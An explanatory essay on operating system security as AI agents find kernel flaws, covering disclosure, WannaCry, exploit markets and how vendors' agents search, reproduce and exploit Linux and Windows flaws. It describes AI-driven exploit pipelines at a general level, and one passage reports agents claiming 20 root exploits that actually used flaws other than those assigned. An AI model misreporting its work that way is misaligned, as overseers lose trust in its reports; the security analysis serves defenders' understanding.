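# Operating system security when AI finds the flaws: Linux, Windows, macOS, iOS and Android

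## What an operating system flaw is and how it gets fixed

An operating system is the software that runs a computer or phone. It starts programs, shares the memory and processor among them, and handles the disk, screen and network. Linux, Windows, macOS, iOS and Android run most of the world's computers and phones, and all five contain programming mistakes. Most of these mistakes are harmless or annoying, but some let a person do what the system should forbid. Operating system security consists largely of finding and repairing those mistakes before anyone can use them. In 2026 AI systems began to find them by the hundred, but the people who repair them had built their routines for a much slower rate of discovery.

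### The kernel and its permissions

Every operating system has a kernel, the core that controls memory, hardware and the permissions of every program. The processor helps to keep the kernel separate from everything else. Microsoft's *User mode and kernel mode* describes how this works on Windows, and the other four systems use the same principle. Ordinary applications run in user mode, where each has a private region of memory and cannot alter another application's data, so if one crashes, the rest keep running. Kernel code runs in kernel mode, where everything shares a single region of memory. Many drivers, the software that operates devices such as graphics chips, also run in kernel mode, and a driver that writes to the wrong place can damage the operating system's data or crash the whole machine.

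A user-mode program that needs to open a file or send something over the network has to go through the kernel, which checks whose program it is. On Linux, an ordinary user can change only certain files, while an account named root can do almost anything. The Android Open Source Project's *Application Sandbox* explains that Android applies the same idea to apps by giving each one its own user identity, so the kernel separates two apps on a phone much as it would separate two users of one computer. One app cannot read another's data or dial the phone without permission, and on a properly configured phone an attacker trying to break out of an app generally has to get past the kernel's protections.

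That makes the kernel the most valuable target for an attacker, and it is large. The Linux kernel has more than 40 million lines of code, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026). When OpenAI's security team set AI agents to search it in October 2026, the agents first picked out the security-relevant parts that a user with few permissions can reach. These made up about 7% of the code, which is still nearly three million lines.

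### Five systems, three kernels

Android runs on the Linux kernel, with changes by Google and by phone and chip makers. Apple's macOS and iOS share a kernel called XNU, and Windows has its own. So a flaw in one kernel can turn up in products that look unrelated, such as a web server and a phone.

| System | Who owns the code | Is it open? | Who ships updates | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | No single owner; thousands of contributors | Yes | Kernel maintainers publish fixes; distributions deliver them | New kernel versions most weeks; each distribution has its own schedule |
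| Windows | Microsoft | No | Microsoft | Monthly, on the second Tuesday, plus urgent fixes |
| macOS | Apple | Partly, including XNU | Apple | No fixed day |
| iOS | Apple | Partly, including XNU | Apple | No fixed day |
| Android | Google leads; phone and chip makers add their own parts | Mostly; many makers' additions are closed | Google publishes fixes; phone makers deliver most of them | Monthly from Google; varies by maker |

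A distribution, such as Ubuntu, Debian or Red Hat, is an organisation's package of the Linux kernel with the other software a working computer needs. "Partly open" is a broad label for Apple's systems. iVerify, a phone security company, notes that many important components of iOS are closed and change very often, so outsiders have to work out how they function from the finished product. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Google's June 2026 Android update fixed 124 flaws, one of which attackers were already using, but most phones get such fixes only once their makers have adapted and sent them. The Android row does not show this delay.

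People in the field sometimes informally call these systems "tier 1", meaning the few whose failure would affect most computers. No government agency or standards body appears to define the term for operating systems. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) uses the phrase "tier-one component" when explaining the consequences of a false alarm in products such as Windows, but does not define it. *Operating System Components*, an unofficial guide to testing priorities, has its own scale. It gives XNU 52 points out of 70 and a "High" tier, and it gives three times as much weight to how widely people use the software as to how complicated it is.

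### How a programming mistake becomes a security flaw

A flaw, also called a vulnerability, is a software mistake that lets someone do what the system should forbid. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* defines it slightly more widely, as a condition or behaviour that allows someone to violate a security policy, written or unwritten. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has spent decades passing reports of flaws between the people who find them and the companies that must fix them.

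Many flaws come from the kernels' programming languages, mainly C and to a lesser extent C++. Both are fast and give close control of the hardware, but they leave programmers to manage memory. For example, a program might set aside room for a twenty-character name and receive two hundred characters. C does not check the length, so the extra characters overwrite whatever is next in memory, which programmers call a buffer overflow. Usually the program crashes. But if the neighbouring memory holds a record of the user's permissions or the address of the next instruction to run, a sender who chooses the extra characters carefully can change those permissions or control what the machine runs next.

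Another common mistake is use-after-free, in which a program gives a piece of memory back to the system but keeps using it after the system has given it to something else. Inside a kernel, where all code shares one region of memory, either mistake can let an attacker take full control of the machine. LWN, a news site about Linux development, lists both among the flaws that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found in the Linux kernel.

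Newer languages such as Rust, Go and Swift remove most of this risk. They check that a program stays within the memory it has set aside and return that memory automatically, as SoS-VO's *NSA & CISA Urge Adoption of Memory‑Safe Languages to Prevent Critical Vulnerabilities* explains. *New Guidance Released for Reducing Memory-Related Vulnerabilities* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, calls adopting such languages the most comprehensive protection against memory flaws.

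The best evidence that Rust reduces memory flaws comes from Android. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reported that memory flaws had fallen below 20% of all Android flaws for the first time. Google (2025) put the density of memory flaws in Android's Rust code at about a thousandth of that in its C and C++ code. The figures are Google's own, and the Rust code probably does somewhat different jobs, but the difference is so large that the estimate could be well off and Rust would still have far fewer memory flaws. Writing new code in Rust does little to fix the tens of millions of lines of C already in use.

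In a logic flaw, the code handles memory correctly and does what the programmer wrote, but the rule the programmer wrote is wrong. IT Brew's *What you need to know about Google's AI exploit discovery* describes one outside operating systems. Criminals, apparently with AI's help, found a way around the second login check in a popular administration tool because a developer had built in an assumption about what the program could trust. They still needed a valid password. No memory check would have caught the flaw. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), a Google review of the flaws that attackers used in 2025, observes that vendors have more trouble detecting logic flaws because the software is behaving as designed. Memory mistakes made up roughly 35% of the flaws in the review, but much of the rest came from business software and network equipment, and use-after-free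 remained a leading way into kernels.

### What attackers do with a flaw

An exploit is a working program that uses a flaw. The security writer Schneier, in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?*, compares a flaw to a tax loophole and an exploit to the avoidance scheme built on it. After a flaw is found, someone still has to write the exploit, and for many flaws nobody does.

Privilege escalation is one of the two kinds of exploit that matter most for operating systems. It takes someone from limited access on a machine to full control of it. It does not by itself let anyone in from the internet, as Infobae's *OpenAI gastó USD 1,2 millones en agentes de IA para hallar fallas* (2026) points out about the Linux flaws that OpenAI found. In April 2026 the security company Theori published an example called Copy Fail, a single program that gave an ordinary user root access on most major Linux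 distributions without any changes to the program.

Flaws that require local access matter wherever strangers' code shares a kernel with other people's work. Schneier's examples include customers renting space on the same server, automated jobs that test strangers' code, and AI agents that can run commands. In each case, the attacker is already "local".

Remote code execution means running one's own program on someone else's machine, over a network or through a file they open. In May 2026 Microsoft described MDASH, a system of more than a hundred AI agents. According to Resilient Cyber, MDASH had found 16 new flaws in the parts of Windows that handle networking and logins, including four remote code execution flaws rated "critical".

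Attackers often need to use several flaws in sequence, which is called an exploit chain. Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for flaws, demonstrated one on Google's Pixel 10 phone. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), a flaw in the audio decoding software let the researchers break in remotely, and a flaw in a video chip's driver then gave them access to the kernel. The attack required no action from the phone's owner. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had combined four flaws to escape a web browser and get past the operating system's protections. Chains also distort statistics. Charrier and colleagues found several in 2025 with three or more flaws each, which raised their count of mobile flaws without a matching rise in attacks.

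### Zero-days, N-days and catalogue numbers

A zero-day, in the broad sense, is a flaw that has no patch, because the vendor does not know about it or has not fixed it yet. An N-day is a flaw that is public and patched but still present on machines without the patch. People use both terms loosely. For example, TechTarget's *zero-day vulnerability* calls a flaw an N-day as soon as it is public, even if no patch exists.

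CERT/CC's *Improving Definitions of Common Terms* lists three meanings of "zero-day vulnerability": a flaw that neither the vendor nor the public knows about, one that becomes public before the vendor knows about it, and one that becomes public before a fix exists. Two experts can therefore call the same flaw a zero-day without noticing that they are using different definitions. The test in NIST's *Zero-Day Attack*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, is whether the flaw was previously unknown.

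The number of zero-days depends heavily on the definition. Google's count, by Charrier and colleagues, includes a flaw only if someone maliciously used it before a patch was public. The total for 2025 was 90 zero-days, 39 of them in operating systems. OpenAI's October 2026 run produced exploits for 948 distinct Linux flaws. Nearly all were zero-days in the broad sense when the agents found them, but Google would count only those that an attacker had also been using.

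A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is the public catalogue number of a known flaw, which lets everyone refer to the same one. A separate severity rating shows how bad the flaw is, usually as a score from 0 to 10, where 9 or above is critical, or as a word from the vendor's own scale.

Linux shows why the number of flaws should be kept separate from their severity. TechSpot (2026) reported that the number of CVEs fixed in each Linux release had climbed from around 500 to nearly 2,000. Yet Sultan (2026), in *Linux kernel CVEs published since 2026-07-01*, reviewed all 481 published in July and judged that none needed an emergency patch across the industry. A few were urgent for particular setups, a difference that a single severity score can't capture. One let a rented virtual machine take over the computer hosting it, which is alarming for a company that rents out such machines on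 certain AMD processors but irrelevant to a laptop owner.

### Six steps from discovery to installation

A flaw is found, reported and triaged, and then a fix is written, released and installed. These six steps closely follow CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, which adapts an international standard for handling flaws.

The finder may be an academic, a company's own employee, a criminal or, increasingly, an AI system under someone's direction. Flaws can go undiscovered for a long time. The oldest that Anthropic had found with Mythos Preview was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security.

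A well-meaning finder then reports the flaw to the vendor (the organisation that makes or maintains the software) or to a go-between such as CERT/CC. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* directs reports to a private mailing list of security officers, who help check them and prepare a fix.

Triage is checking whether a report is real, how serious it is and who should fix it. CERT/CC warns that some reports are too vague to reproduce and others describe a problem the vendor already knows about. Good reports also have to wait in a queue. In its October run, OpenAI used AI agents for a first round of triage, and they reproduced 1,724 of 2,308 suspected flaws in the Linux kernel. People then reviewed each result before it went to the kernel's maintainers.

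The vendor's engineers write and test the fix, sometimes starting from one the finder sent. AI-written patches are proposals at this stage, and Infobae reports that OpenAI's patches were suggestions for the maintainers to evaluate.

The vendor also releases the fix, and on Windows and Apple's systems the fix and the announcement of the flaw usually come out together. The process is less orderly on Linux because its code is public. The fix for Copy Fail entered the main kernel code on 1 April 2026, Theori announced the flaw on 29 April, and distributions were still releasing repaired kernels in mid-May.

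The last step is installing the fix, which may be done by a company's technicians, a phone's owner or an automatic updater. The time between a fix's release and its installation on a given machine is called the patch gap. Schneier notes that the gap is longer in large organisations, which test updates first in case they break something. CERT/CC uses the term "forever day" for a flaw that will probably never be patched, because the vendor has dropped the product or gone out of business, or because the operator has decided to leave the flaw alone.

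A flaw is known only to its finder until it is reported. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder then tells the vendor first and the public later, usually by an agreed deadline. Both normally keep quiet while the vendor prepares a fix, because a public warning without a fix helps attackers more than it helps anyone else. This period, called the embargo, ends when the fix is released, or at the deadline if the vendor is late. In November 2026, Project Zero and Anthropic both announced moves from 90-day deadlines towards 30-day ones, according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*.

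An embargo can also fail early. The causes CERT/CC names include leaks, which become more likely the more people know and the longer they have to wait, evidence that attackers are already using the flaw, and rediscovery, when a second party finds the same flaw independently. AI makes rediscovery more likely, because when one model can find a flaw, another often can too. Hackaday reports that Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still leads its development, regards any flaw found with AI as public from the start, which would make an embargo on it pointless.

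## Why a few operating systems are a national concern

If word of a flaw in Windows or the Linux kernel leaks before the fix is ready, hospitals, banks and ministries in many countries are in danger on the same day, because they all run the same flawed code. A similar leak about a little-used program endangers only a few users.

*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) explained how relying on a few operating systems can threaten a whole society. Some targets are unique and indispensable, such as the computers that handle emergency calls, but a country can list those and pay experts to guard them. Geer and his colleagues worried more about cascade failure, in which an attack spreads by itself because every computer it captures starts attacking others. When nearly all computers share a flaw, the attacking program doesn't have to work out what kind of machine it has reached.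 Spare computers protect against ordinary breakdowns but not against this kind of attack, because they have the flaw too.

Most flaws can't start a cascade on their own, because that takes remote code execution. The Linux flaws from OpenAI's October run don't allow it. The critical Windows flaws that Microsoft's MDASH agents found are closer to what Geer's group feared.

### Who runs what

Windows runs most desktop computers, but Microsoft publishes no official statistics on its share, according to Le Comptoir du Hardware's *Windows 11 a 5 ans* (2026). Most people therefore quote StatCounter's estimates, which are based on visits to more than a million websites. Linux Stans' *Windows Under 60% as Linux Hits a Yearly High* (2026) gives StatCounter's figure for Windows as 56.61% in June 2026, and Linux Stans' *Linux Hits 7.53% Desktop Share* (2026) gives it as 71.18% in July. TecnoAndroid's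 *macOS triplica la quota di mercato, Windows crolla di 15 punti* (2026) gives 63.03% for August.

Windows probably runs on between 60% and 80% of desktops. The estimate is rough because StatCounter's figures change faster than people replace their computers. In June StatCounter could not identify the system behind 21.45% of visits, and the Windows and "unknown" shares had been moving in opposite directions for months, which suggests that it was reclassifying the same traffic. TecnoAndroid credits a new MacBook for the jump in macOS from 7.72% in July to 15.08% in August. I'm wary of that explanation because StatCounter also splits Macs between "OS X" and "macOS" entries, which already added up to almost 20% in July. Moving visits from the old label to the new one would produce the same jump.

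Phones are easier to count because analysts can track sales. Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* (2026) gives these shares of phones sold in the third quarter of 2026. HarmonyOS is the operating system of the Chinese phone maker Huawei.

| Market | Android | iOS | HarmonyOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 74% | 21% | 5% |
| United States | 46% | 54% | not listed |
| China | 60% | 18% | 22% |
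| India | 92% | 8% | not listed |

The same flaw therefore matters more in some countries than in others. A serious Android flaw concerns nearly every new phone in India but fewer than half of new phones in the United States. Shares of use differ from shares of sales, perhaps because iPhones stay in use longer. MobiLoud (2026), quoting StatCounter, puts Android at 68.5% of mobile web traffic from January to September and iOS at 31.3%. No other system reaches 0.1% in the same data, which is hard to reconcile with Huawei's sales in China, so web counts evidently miss or mislabel many Chinese phones.

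On servers, though, Linux is more common than Windows. W3Techs' *Usage statistics and market shares of operating systems for websites* (2026) found that 92.0% of the websites whose operating system it could identify ran on the Unix family, which includes Linux, and 8.2% ran on Windows. W3Techs' *Usage statistics of Linux for websites* (2026) positively identified Linux on 61.7%, and much of the remaining Unix share is probably Linux too. These figures count websites, so they leave out internal servers such as those of a hospital or a tax office.

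Microsoft itself now depends on Linux. The company says that more than two-thirds of the processor cores its customers use in Azure, its cloud service, run Linux, according to Redmond Magazine's *Microsoft Pushes Further Into Linux with Azure Linux 4.0 Rollout* (2026). Microsoft 365, which provides email and documents to many offices, also relies on Linux. A ministry with Windows laptops and Microsoft 365 accounts therefore needs both systems to be secure, even if no one there chose Linux. Android phones also use the Linux kernel, so market shares by brand understate how much of the world runs related code.

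Governments rarely publish which system each public service uses. England's health service is an exception, because auditors went through it after an attack.

### WannaCry

On 12 May 2017 a program called WannaCry began locking Windows computers and demanding money to unlock them. It reached more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), which examined the attack's effect on England's National Health Service (NHS).

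The attack used a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files within an organisation. The US National Security Agency had built an exploit for the flaw and kept it secret. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017. In April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the agency's exploit, and in May WannaCry's makers used it. By then the flaw was an N-day, and anyone who had installed the March patch was safe.

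Many parts of the NHS had not installed the patch. NHS Digital, the service's technology body, sent alerts on 17 March and 28 April asking hospitals to apply it, but nobody had a formal way of checking whether they did, and NHS Digital could not compel them. It had inspected cyber-security at 88 of the 236 trusts, the organisations that run hospitals and other services, and none had passed.

WannaCry disrupted at least 80 NHS trusts. It locked 34 of them out of devices. The other 46 were not infected but still lost services, some because they had shut down email and other systems as a precaution and some because they shared data with an infected trust. WannaCry also infected 603 other NHS organisations, including 595 doctors' practices. Five hospitals had to send emergency patients elsewhere. The NHS counted 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the total at about 19,494. At least 139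 people with an urgent referral for possible cancer had it cancelled. NHS organisations reported no harm to patients. At the time of the audit, the NHS had not calculated the cost of the attack or counted the ambulances diverted.

The attack could have been much worse. That evening a security researcher activated a "kill-switch" in WannaCry, which stopped it from locking more machines. NHS infections were concentrated in the regions WannaCry had reached earlier in the day. By Sunday evening, two days into the emergency, 44% of doctors' practices had applied the necessary patches.

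Most of the devices that WannaCry infected ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, although people often blame the attack on older software. About 5% of NHS equipment still ran Windows XP, for which Microsoft had stopped issuing patches, and some of it was built into MRI scanners that hospitals could not update themselves. In a statement reproduced in the ICO's *NHS cyber attack*, Amyas Morse, the head of the National Audit Office, called the attack "relatively unsophisticated" and said that basic security practice would have prevented it. Firewalls, which filter traffic between networks, would have protected even the unpatched machines.

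Old versions are still common. According to Le Comptoir du Hardware, 27.8% of Windows desktops ran Windows 10 in October 2026, a year after Microsoft ended ordinary support for it. Microsoft still offers security fixes for those machines under an extension, so they are better protected than Windows XP machines were in 2017, if their owners install the fixes.

### The monoculture argument

Farmers call a field with a single crop a monoculture, and one disease can destroy all of it. Geer and colleagues applied the word to Windows, which then accounted for 94% of the consumer operating systems sold in the United States. Their main remedy was to limit each operating system to no more than half of the computers in a critical industry or in a government. They also proposed making Microsoft offer programs such as Office on rival systems, so that customers could leave Windows without losing their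 documents. They did not want to split Microsoft into an operating system company and an applications company, because they thought this would create two monopolies.

The computer industry trade association that published the report had campaigned against Microsoft during the US antitrust case, though it said in the introduction that the authors had reached their conclusions independently. Geer lost his job as chief technology officer of the consulting company @Stake after the report came out, according to CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006).

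Some of the report's reasoning has aged badly. It estimated that Microsoft's systems would have 15 to 35 times as many flaws as competing ones, based not on a count of flaws but on the assumption that complexity rises with the square of the amount of code. The same arithmetic would now count heavily against Linux, whose kernel alone has more than 40 million lines. The report's observation about patching has held up better. In 2003 Microsoft was issuing a patch about every six days, and the report said that few users could keep up.

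The immediate objection to using several operating systems was cost. In *Monoculture* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003), a short printed debate, Dave Aucsmith replied that an organisation with several operating systems has to buy and maintain each one and write its own programs for it. He pointed out that airlines standardise their aircraft because it is cheaper to run one type well, rather than flying as many types as possible in case one has a design defect.

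Schneier, who co-wrote the 2003 report, later came to agree with much of this. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, Schneier (2010) still considered monocultures dangerous but found three weaknesses in the original argument. First, computers with the same operating system differ in other ways, such as their firewalls, settings and antivirus programs, which is partly why the virulent Storm worm reached at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Second, diversity takes expertise, and one system locked down by experts is safer than two maintained by less skilled staff. Third, two systems are only slightly more diverse than one, and adding a second can make a network easier to enter because an attacker needs a flaw in only one of them.

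I think both sides are right about different attacks. A second operating system helps against a worm that would stop every machine on the same day, because half of the machines keep working. But a spy who needs only one way in gets another set of flaws to search. American phones, at 54% iOS and 46% Android, are about as close to Geer's limit as any large market gets. That split would probably prevent one worm from disabling every phone in the country, but it does not protect a diplomat whose own phone is the target.

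Defenders of the single vendor also argue that one rich company can patch everyone at once. This is an advantage over a market of many small vendors, some of which would never produce a patch. But a patch protects only the machines that install it, and WannaCry spread through unpatched machines two months after Microsoft released the fix. Sending one change to everybody is also risky. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows machines.

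Microsoft eventually adopted a kind of diversity that needed no second vendor. In March 2006 it announced that Windows Vista would arrange its code in memory differently from machine to machine. Many exploits depend on knowing where in memory certain code is, so an attack that works on one computer may only crash another. Geer called the change "total vindication". The technique makes exploits harder to write but doesn't remove the flaws.

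I suspect AI somewhat weakens the case for diversity in operating systems. Diversity offered protection partly because attackers had to study a second system, and agents that can search millions of lines of code reduce that work. The cost of running two systems, in staff and duplicated programs, has probably fallen less. Governments have other reasons to leave Windows, however, including cost and dependence on a foreign company. Linux Stans lists France among those moving to Linux.

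### Who buys flaws

A person who finds a flaw in iOS can report it to Apple or sell it. Buyers include intelligence services, companies that make spyware for governments, and brokers who resell exploits. The most expensive product is a "zero-click full chain", a set of exploits that takes complete control of a phone without its owner touching anything.

Trend Micro's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter* (2026) collected brokers' public price lists as of early 2026. Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates that sells to institutional clients, offered $5 million to $7 million for a zero-click chain against an iPhone and $5 million for one against Android. A chain that starts in the Chrome browser and needs one click from the victim was worth $2 million to $3 million. Flaws in network equipment were much cheaper.

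Red Hot Cyber reports still higher offers for flaws in particular messaging apps, up to $8 million for WhatsApp and iMessage, and attributes the rise in prices to greater demand and to devices that are harder to break into. *Russian zero-day broker is willing to pay $20M for zero-day exploits* (Paganini, 2023) reports that the Russian broker Operation Zero offered up to $20 million for iPhone and Android exploits and said the end user was a country outside NATO. These are advertised maximums. The prices buyers actually pay are private, and a very large offer is also good publicity for a broker.

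For comparison, OpenAI spent about $1.2 million on the agents in its October search of Linux, or roughly $1,300 per working exploit. These exploits are far from equivalent to a phone chain, which also has to get in from outside and escape the app it lands in. But privilege escalation is normally the last step in a chain, so if it becomes cheap, the price of a whole chain should eventually fall too. I haven't seen evidence that it has.

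Google's count of attacks gives some idea of who uses these purchases. Charrier and colleagues recorded 90 zero-days for 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. The share in operating systems rose from 40% to 44%, and Microsoft's products accounted for 25 flaws, Google's for 11 and Apple's for 8, according to SecurityWeek. Google could identify a user for 42 of the 90. Computer Weekly's *Spyware suppliers exploit more zero-days than nation states* (2026) reports that spyware companies were the first known users of 15, states of 12 (including 7 for China) and criminals of 9.

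That was the first time spyware companies had come out ahead, but the lead is flimsy. Their phone attacks often need three or more flaws each, so 15 flaws could mean only a handful of separate attacks. More than half of the zero-days have no known user, and a careful intelligence service is presumably better than most at avoiding identification.

Paragon sells spyware called Graphite to governments. In June 2025 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, published forensic evidence that Graphite had infected the iPhones of two journalists in Europe. The attack came through iMessage and required no action from them. Apple had fixed the flaw in February, after the infections, but did not mention it publicly until June. The same exploit would have worked on a minister's iPhone running the same version of iOS.

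### Criminals and rival states

The OECD's *AI Tools Uncover Critical Linux Kernel Vulnerability*, an entry in a monitor of AI incidents, covers Fragnesia, a flaw that AI tools found and that lets an ordinary user take full control of a computer running any major Linux distribution. An AI system wrote the entry, which does not represent the OECD's official view. The entry classes the discovery as harm that has already happened, because exploits are available. I would call it exposure, because a flaw harms nobody until someone uses it. How much harm follows depends on who acts on the flaw first and what they want.

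Criminals mostly want money, so they need many victims who will pay. They can find plenty by exploiting old flaws, because so many machines go unpatched. The Slammer worm, which Geer and colleagues discuss, spread through Windows computers six months after Microsoft released the patch. Installing updates quickly and closing off unnecessary connections provides most of the protection needed against these attackers. AI makes them more dangerous by shortening the time they need to turn a published patch into a working exploit.

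A rival state may want to read a ministry's email for years, or to have a way into the power grid in case of war. It can afford flaws that nobody else knows about, so no patch exists for them. It has reason to use them sparingly, because every use risks discovery. Geer warned in the 2003 debate that constant amateur attacks give professionals cover while they prepare and wait for the right moment.

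Some states appear to be using zero-days less sparingly. Chinese groups used to pass them to a small circle of well-funded teams, according to The Record, but Google now sees more separate groups using the same flaws around the time they become public. Google attributes this to Chinese spies getting faster at writing and sharing exploits. Its examples are flaws in network equipment from Juniper and Ivanti, so it is unclear how far this applies to Windows or Linux.

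The two kinds of attacker can also be hard to tell apart. WannaCry demanded a ransom and looked like an ordinary criminal scheme, but the American and British governments later blamed North Korea for it.

AI-found flaws probably affect criminals and states differently. A criminal who depends on unpatched machines benefits from every newly published flaw, at least until people install the fix. A state with a secret store of flaws can lose one whenever a defender's AI finds it and the vendor repairs it. But the state can also run the same AI search and keep what it finds. How governments decide which flaws to keep is largely secret.

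## How AI systems find and confirm operating system flaws

A vendor, a criminal gang and an intelligence service would all use AI to search the same kernel in much the same way. They would use agents, which are programs in which a language model reads files, runs commands and decides what to try next. Some agents look for likely mistakes in the code, and other agents or people then try to confirm that each mistake is real. Language models are good at writing plausible explanations of why code is unsafe, but some of the explanations are wrong. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI's team easily found thousands of suspected flaws but had more difficulty working out which were real and which the kernel's maintainers should see first.

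### From source code to a patch

The search starts with choosing which code to read, because much of a kernel is out of an attacker's reach or does nothing risky. At Anthropic, the model grades every file from 1 to 5, according to Carlini, Cheng and colleagues in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (2026). A file that only defines some constants gets a 1, and a file that handles raw data from the internet or checks logins gets a 5. The agents start with the 5s and work down. Each agent gets a different file, which keeps hundreds of them from reporting the same flaw.

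The agent then reads its file and suggests possible flaws. Older automatic tools did not read code in this sense. A fuzzer, for example, feeds a program huge amounts of random or slightly damaged input and watches for crashes. According to *An In-depth Analysis of Duplicated Linux Kernel Bug Reports*, by Mu, Wu and colleagues, the fuzzing projects Syzkaller and Syzbot found more kernel bugs in three years than people had found in the previous 20. But fuzzers struggle when a flaw needs an unlikely combination of conditions. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video library that researchers had fuzzed heavily and written papers about fuzzing.

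Agents can also look for copies of known flaws. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes a system that takes a flaw's pattern from its CVE record and searches other programs for the same mistake. The security company Trail of Bits found the models especially good at this.

A model can miss a flaw on one attempt and find it on the next. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* describes how Heelan used OpenAI's o3 model in 2025 to find a new use-after-free in the Linux kernel's file-sharing code. The model could only read code, not run anything. Heelan had been testing several models on a different, known flaw. According to Beebom's *OpenAI's o3 AI Found a Zero-Day Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel*, o3 found the known flaw in 8 of 100 runs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in none. If each run has an independent 8% chance of finding the flaw, 28 runs give about a 90% chance of finding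 it at least once. But each extra run can also produce a false report, so repetition helps only if false reports are easy to reject.

An AI agent can test a suspected flaw by trying to trigger it in a copy of the system running in a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from everything else. If the system fails in the predicted way, the code contains a real mistake, even if the agent explained it poorly. A wrong theory rarely produces the predicted failure, so this test eliminates most false findings before anyone spends time on them. Running the test on the newest version also weeds out flaws that have already been fixed, which account for a significant part of the reports that kernel developers receive, according to the Linux kernel documentation. Help Net Security's *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules* (2026) quotes new guidance that anyone whose tool can't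 produce a working reproducer, the small program that triggers the flaw, should seriously question whether the flaw exists.

A failed reproduction is weaker evidence than a successful one. *A Comprehensive Study of Concurrency Bugs in the Linux Kernel* (Gong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examines bugs that appear only when simultaneous operations happen in an unexpected order. A test can run many times without hitting that order. Other flaws may need a device that the virtual machine doesn't have.

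Once a flaw has been reproduced, the next step is to assess its severity, meaning what an attacker could gain from it. Anthropic's internal tests grade crashes on a five-step scale, from an ordinary crash to complete control over what the program does next. Across about 7,000 entry points in open-source programs, Mythos Preview reached the top step on ten. Its predecessors, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, each reached the third step once and went no higher. Building a working exploit is the most convincing way to establish severity, but it leaves the defender with a collection of working attacks to keep secure until the patches are out.

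Agents can also write the patch. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, OpenAI gives its model the source code and tells it to run automatic checks, follow the style of the surrounding code and look for the same mistake elsewhere. Rerunning the reproducer shows whether the patch stops that particular failure, but not whether it breaks something else or hides a deeper mistake. Kernel reviewers also often ask for changes that the original crash wouldn't suggest. People still read the patches partly for these reasons.

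### Memory flaws and logic flaws

Memory flaws suit this process best. A tool called Address Sanitizer adds checks to a program and reports when it touches memory it shouldn't, so the agent gets a clear yes or no. Anthropic's earlier model Opus 4.6 produced 112 bug reports for the Firefox browser, and all of them turned out to be real. Carlini and colleagues say the tool separates real bugs from hallucinations "perfectly". It does confirm that the memory error happens, but it doesn't show that an attacker could cause the error on an ordinary machine or gain anything from it.

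Programs written in memory-safe languages can still contain memory errors where they work directly with hardware. Carlini and colleagues report one in such a program, a virtual machine monitor that keeps rented virtual machines apart on a shared computer. Mythos Preview could not turn the error into a working exploit.

Address Sanitizer does not detect logic flaws. Dirty Frag and Copy Fail 2, logic flaws made public in May 2026, could each give an ordinary Linux user root access, and a failed exploit attempt did not crash the kernel, according to iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*. A checker needs a statement of the rule the code was supposed to enforce to catch a logic flaw, and often nobody wrote that rule down.

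Unauthorized root access is easy to test for because everyone agrees that it is a flaw. A test can start as an ordinary user, run the suspected exploit and check whether it has become root. This kind of test can't determine whether one department's staff should be able to read another's calendar. AI searches therefore probably find more of the flaws that a machine can confirm, and a low count of logic flaws may reflect the limits of the tests more than the security of the code.

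### OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel

OpenAI described its October search for flaws in a November 2026 research post, *A thousand fewer paths to root*. The agents searched the newest kernel and attacked machines running a standard desktop distribution with its usual protections on. According to Enter.co's *OpenAI*, they chose 5,034 targets in the code to read. They finished proposing flaws within 12 hours and tested them in 30.

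| What OpenAI counted | Number | Share of the row above | Whole cost divided by number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets to read | 5,034 | – | $241 |
| Suspected flaws | 2,308 | – | $526 |
| Reproduced flaws | 1,724 | 74.7% | $704 |
| Distinct flaws with a working root exploit | 948 | 55.0% | $1,280 |

Of the suspected flaws, 41% led to distinct ways of gaining root access. OpenAI's paying customers would be charged a total of $1,213,430 for that much use of the model. This excludes the cost of the researchers' work reviewing the exploits, patches and severity ratings over ten days.

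TechRadar reports that wrong analysis explained only 3%, or about 18, of the 584 suspected flaws that the agents could not reproduce. Some of the others may have depended on rare timing or missing hardware, in which case the agents were right more than 74.7% of the time. The drop from 1,724 to 948 also doesn't mean that 776 findings were false. The agents built 1,169 working root exploits, and OpenAI merged those that used the same flaw. The agents also produced 291 demonstrations of flaws that leak kernel information, which can help an attacker but don't give root access by themselves.

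Root access alone does not show that an agent exploited the flaw it was assigned. In an early run, agents reported 200 successful exploits that all reached root, but human reviewers found that 20 of them had used a different, unknown flaw. OpenAI then tightened the agents' rules and added a separate check that each exploit uses the assigned flaw.

An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, found 166 privilege escalation flaws in July for $513,690, about $3,090 each. The October run cost 2.4 times as much and found 5.7 times as many flaws, so the cost per flaw fell by almost 60% in three months. TechRadar also reports 24 exploits for GPT-5.5-Cyber but gives no cost. OpenAI may also have improved its instructions and tools between the runs, so the newer model probably doesn't account for all of the improvement.

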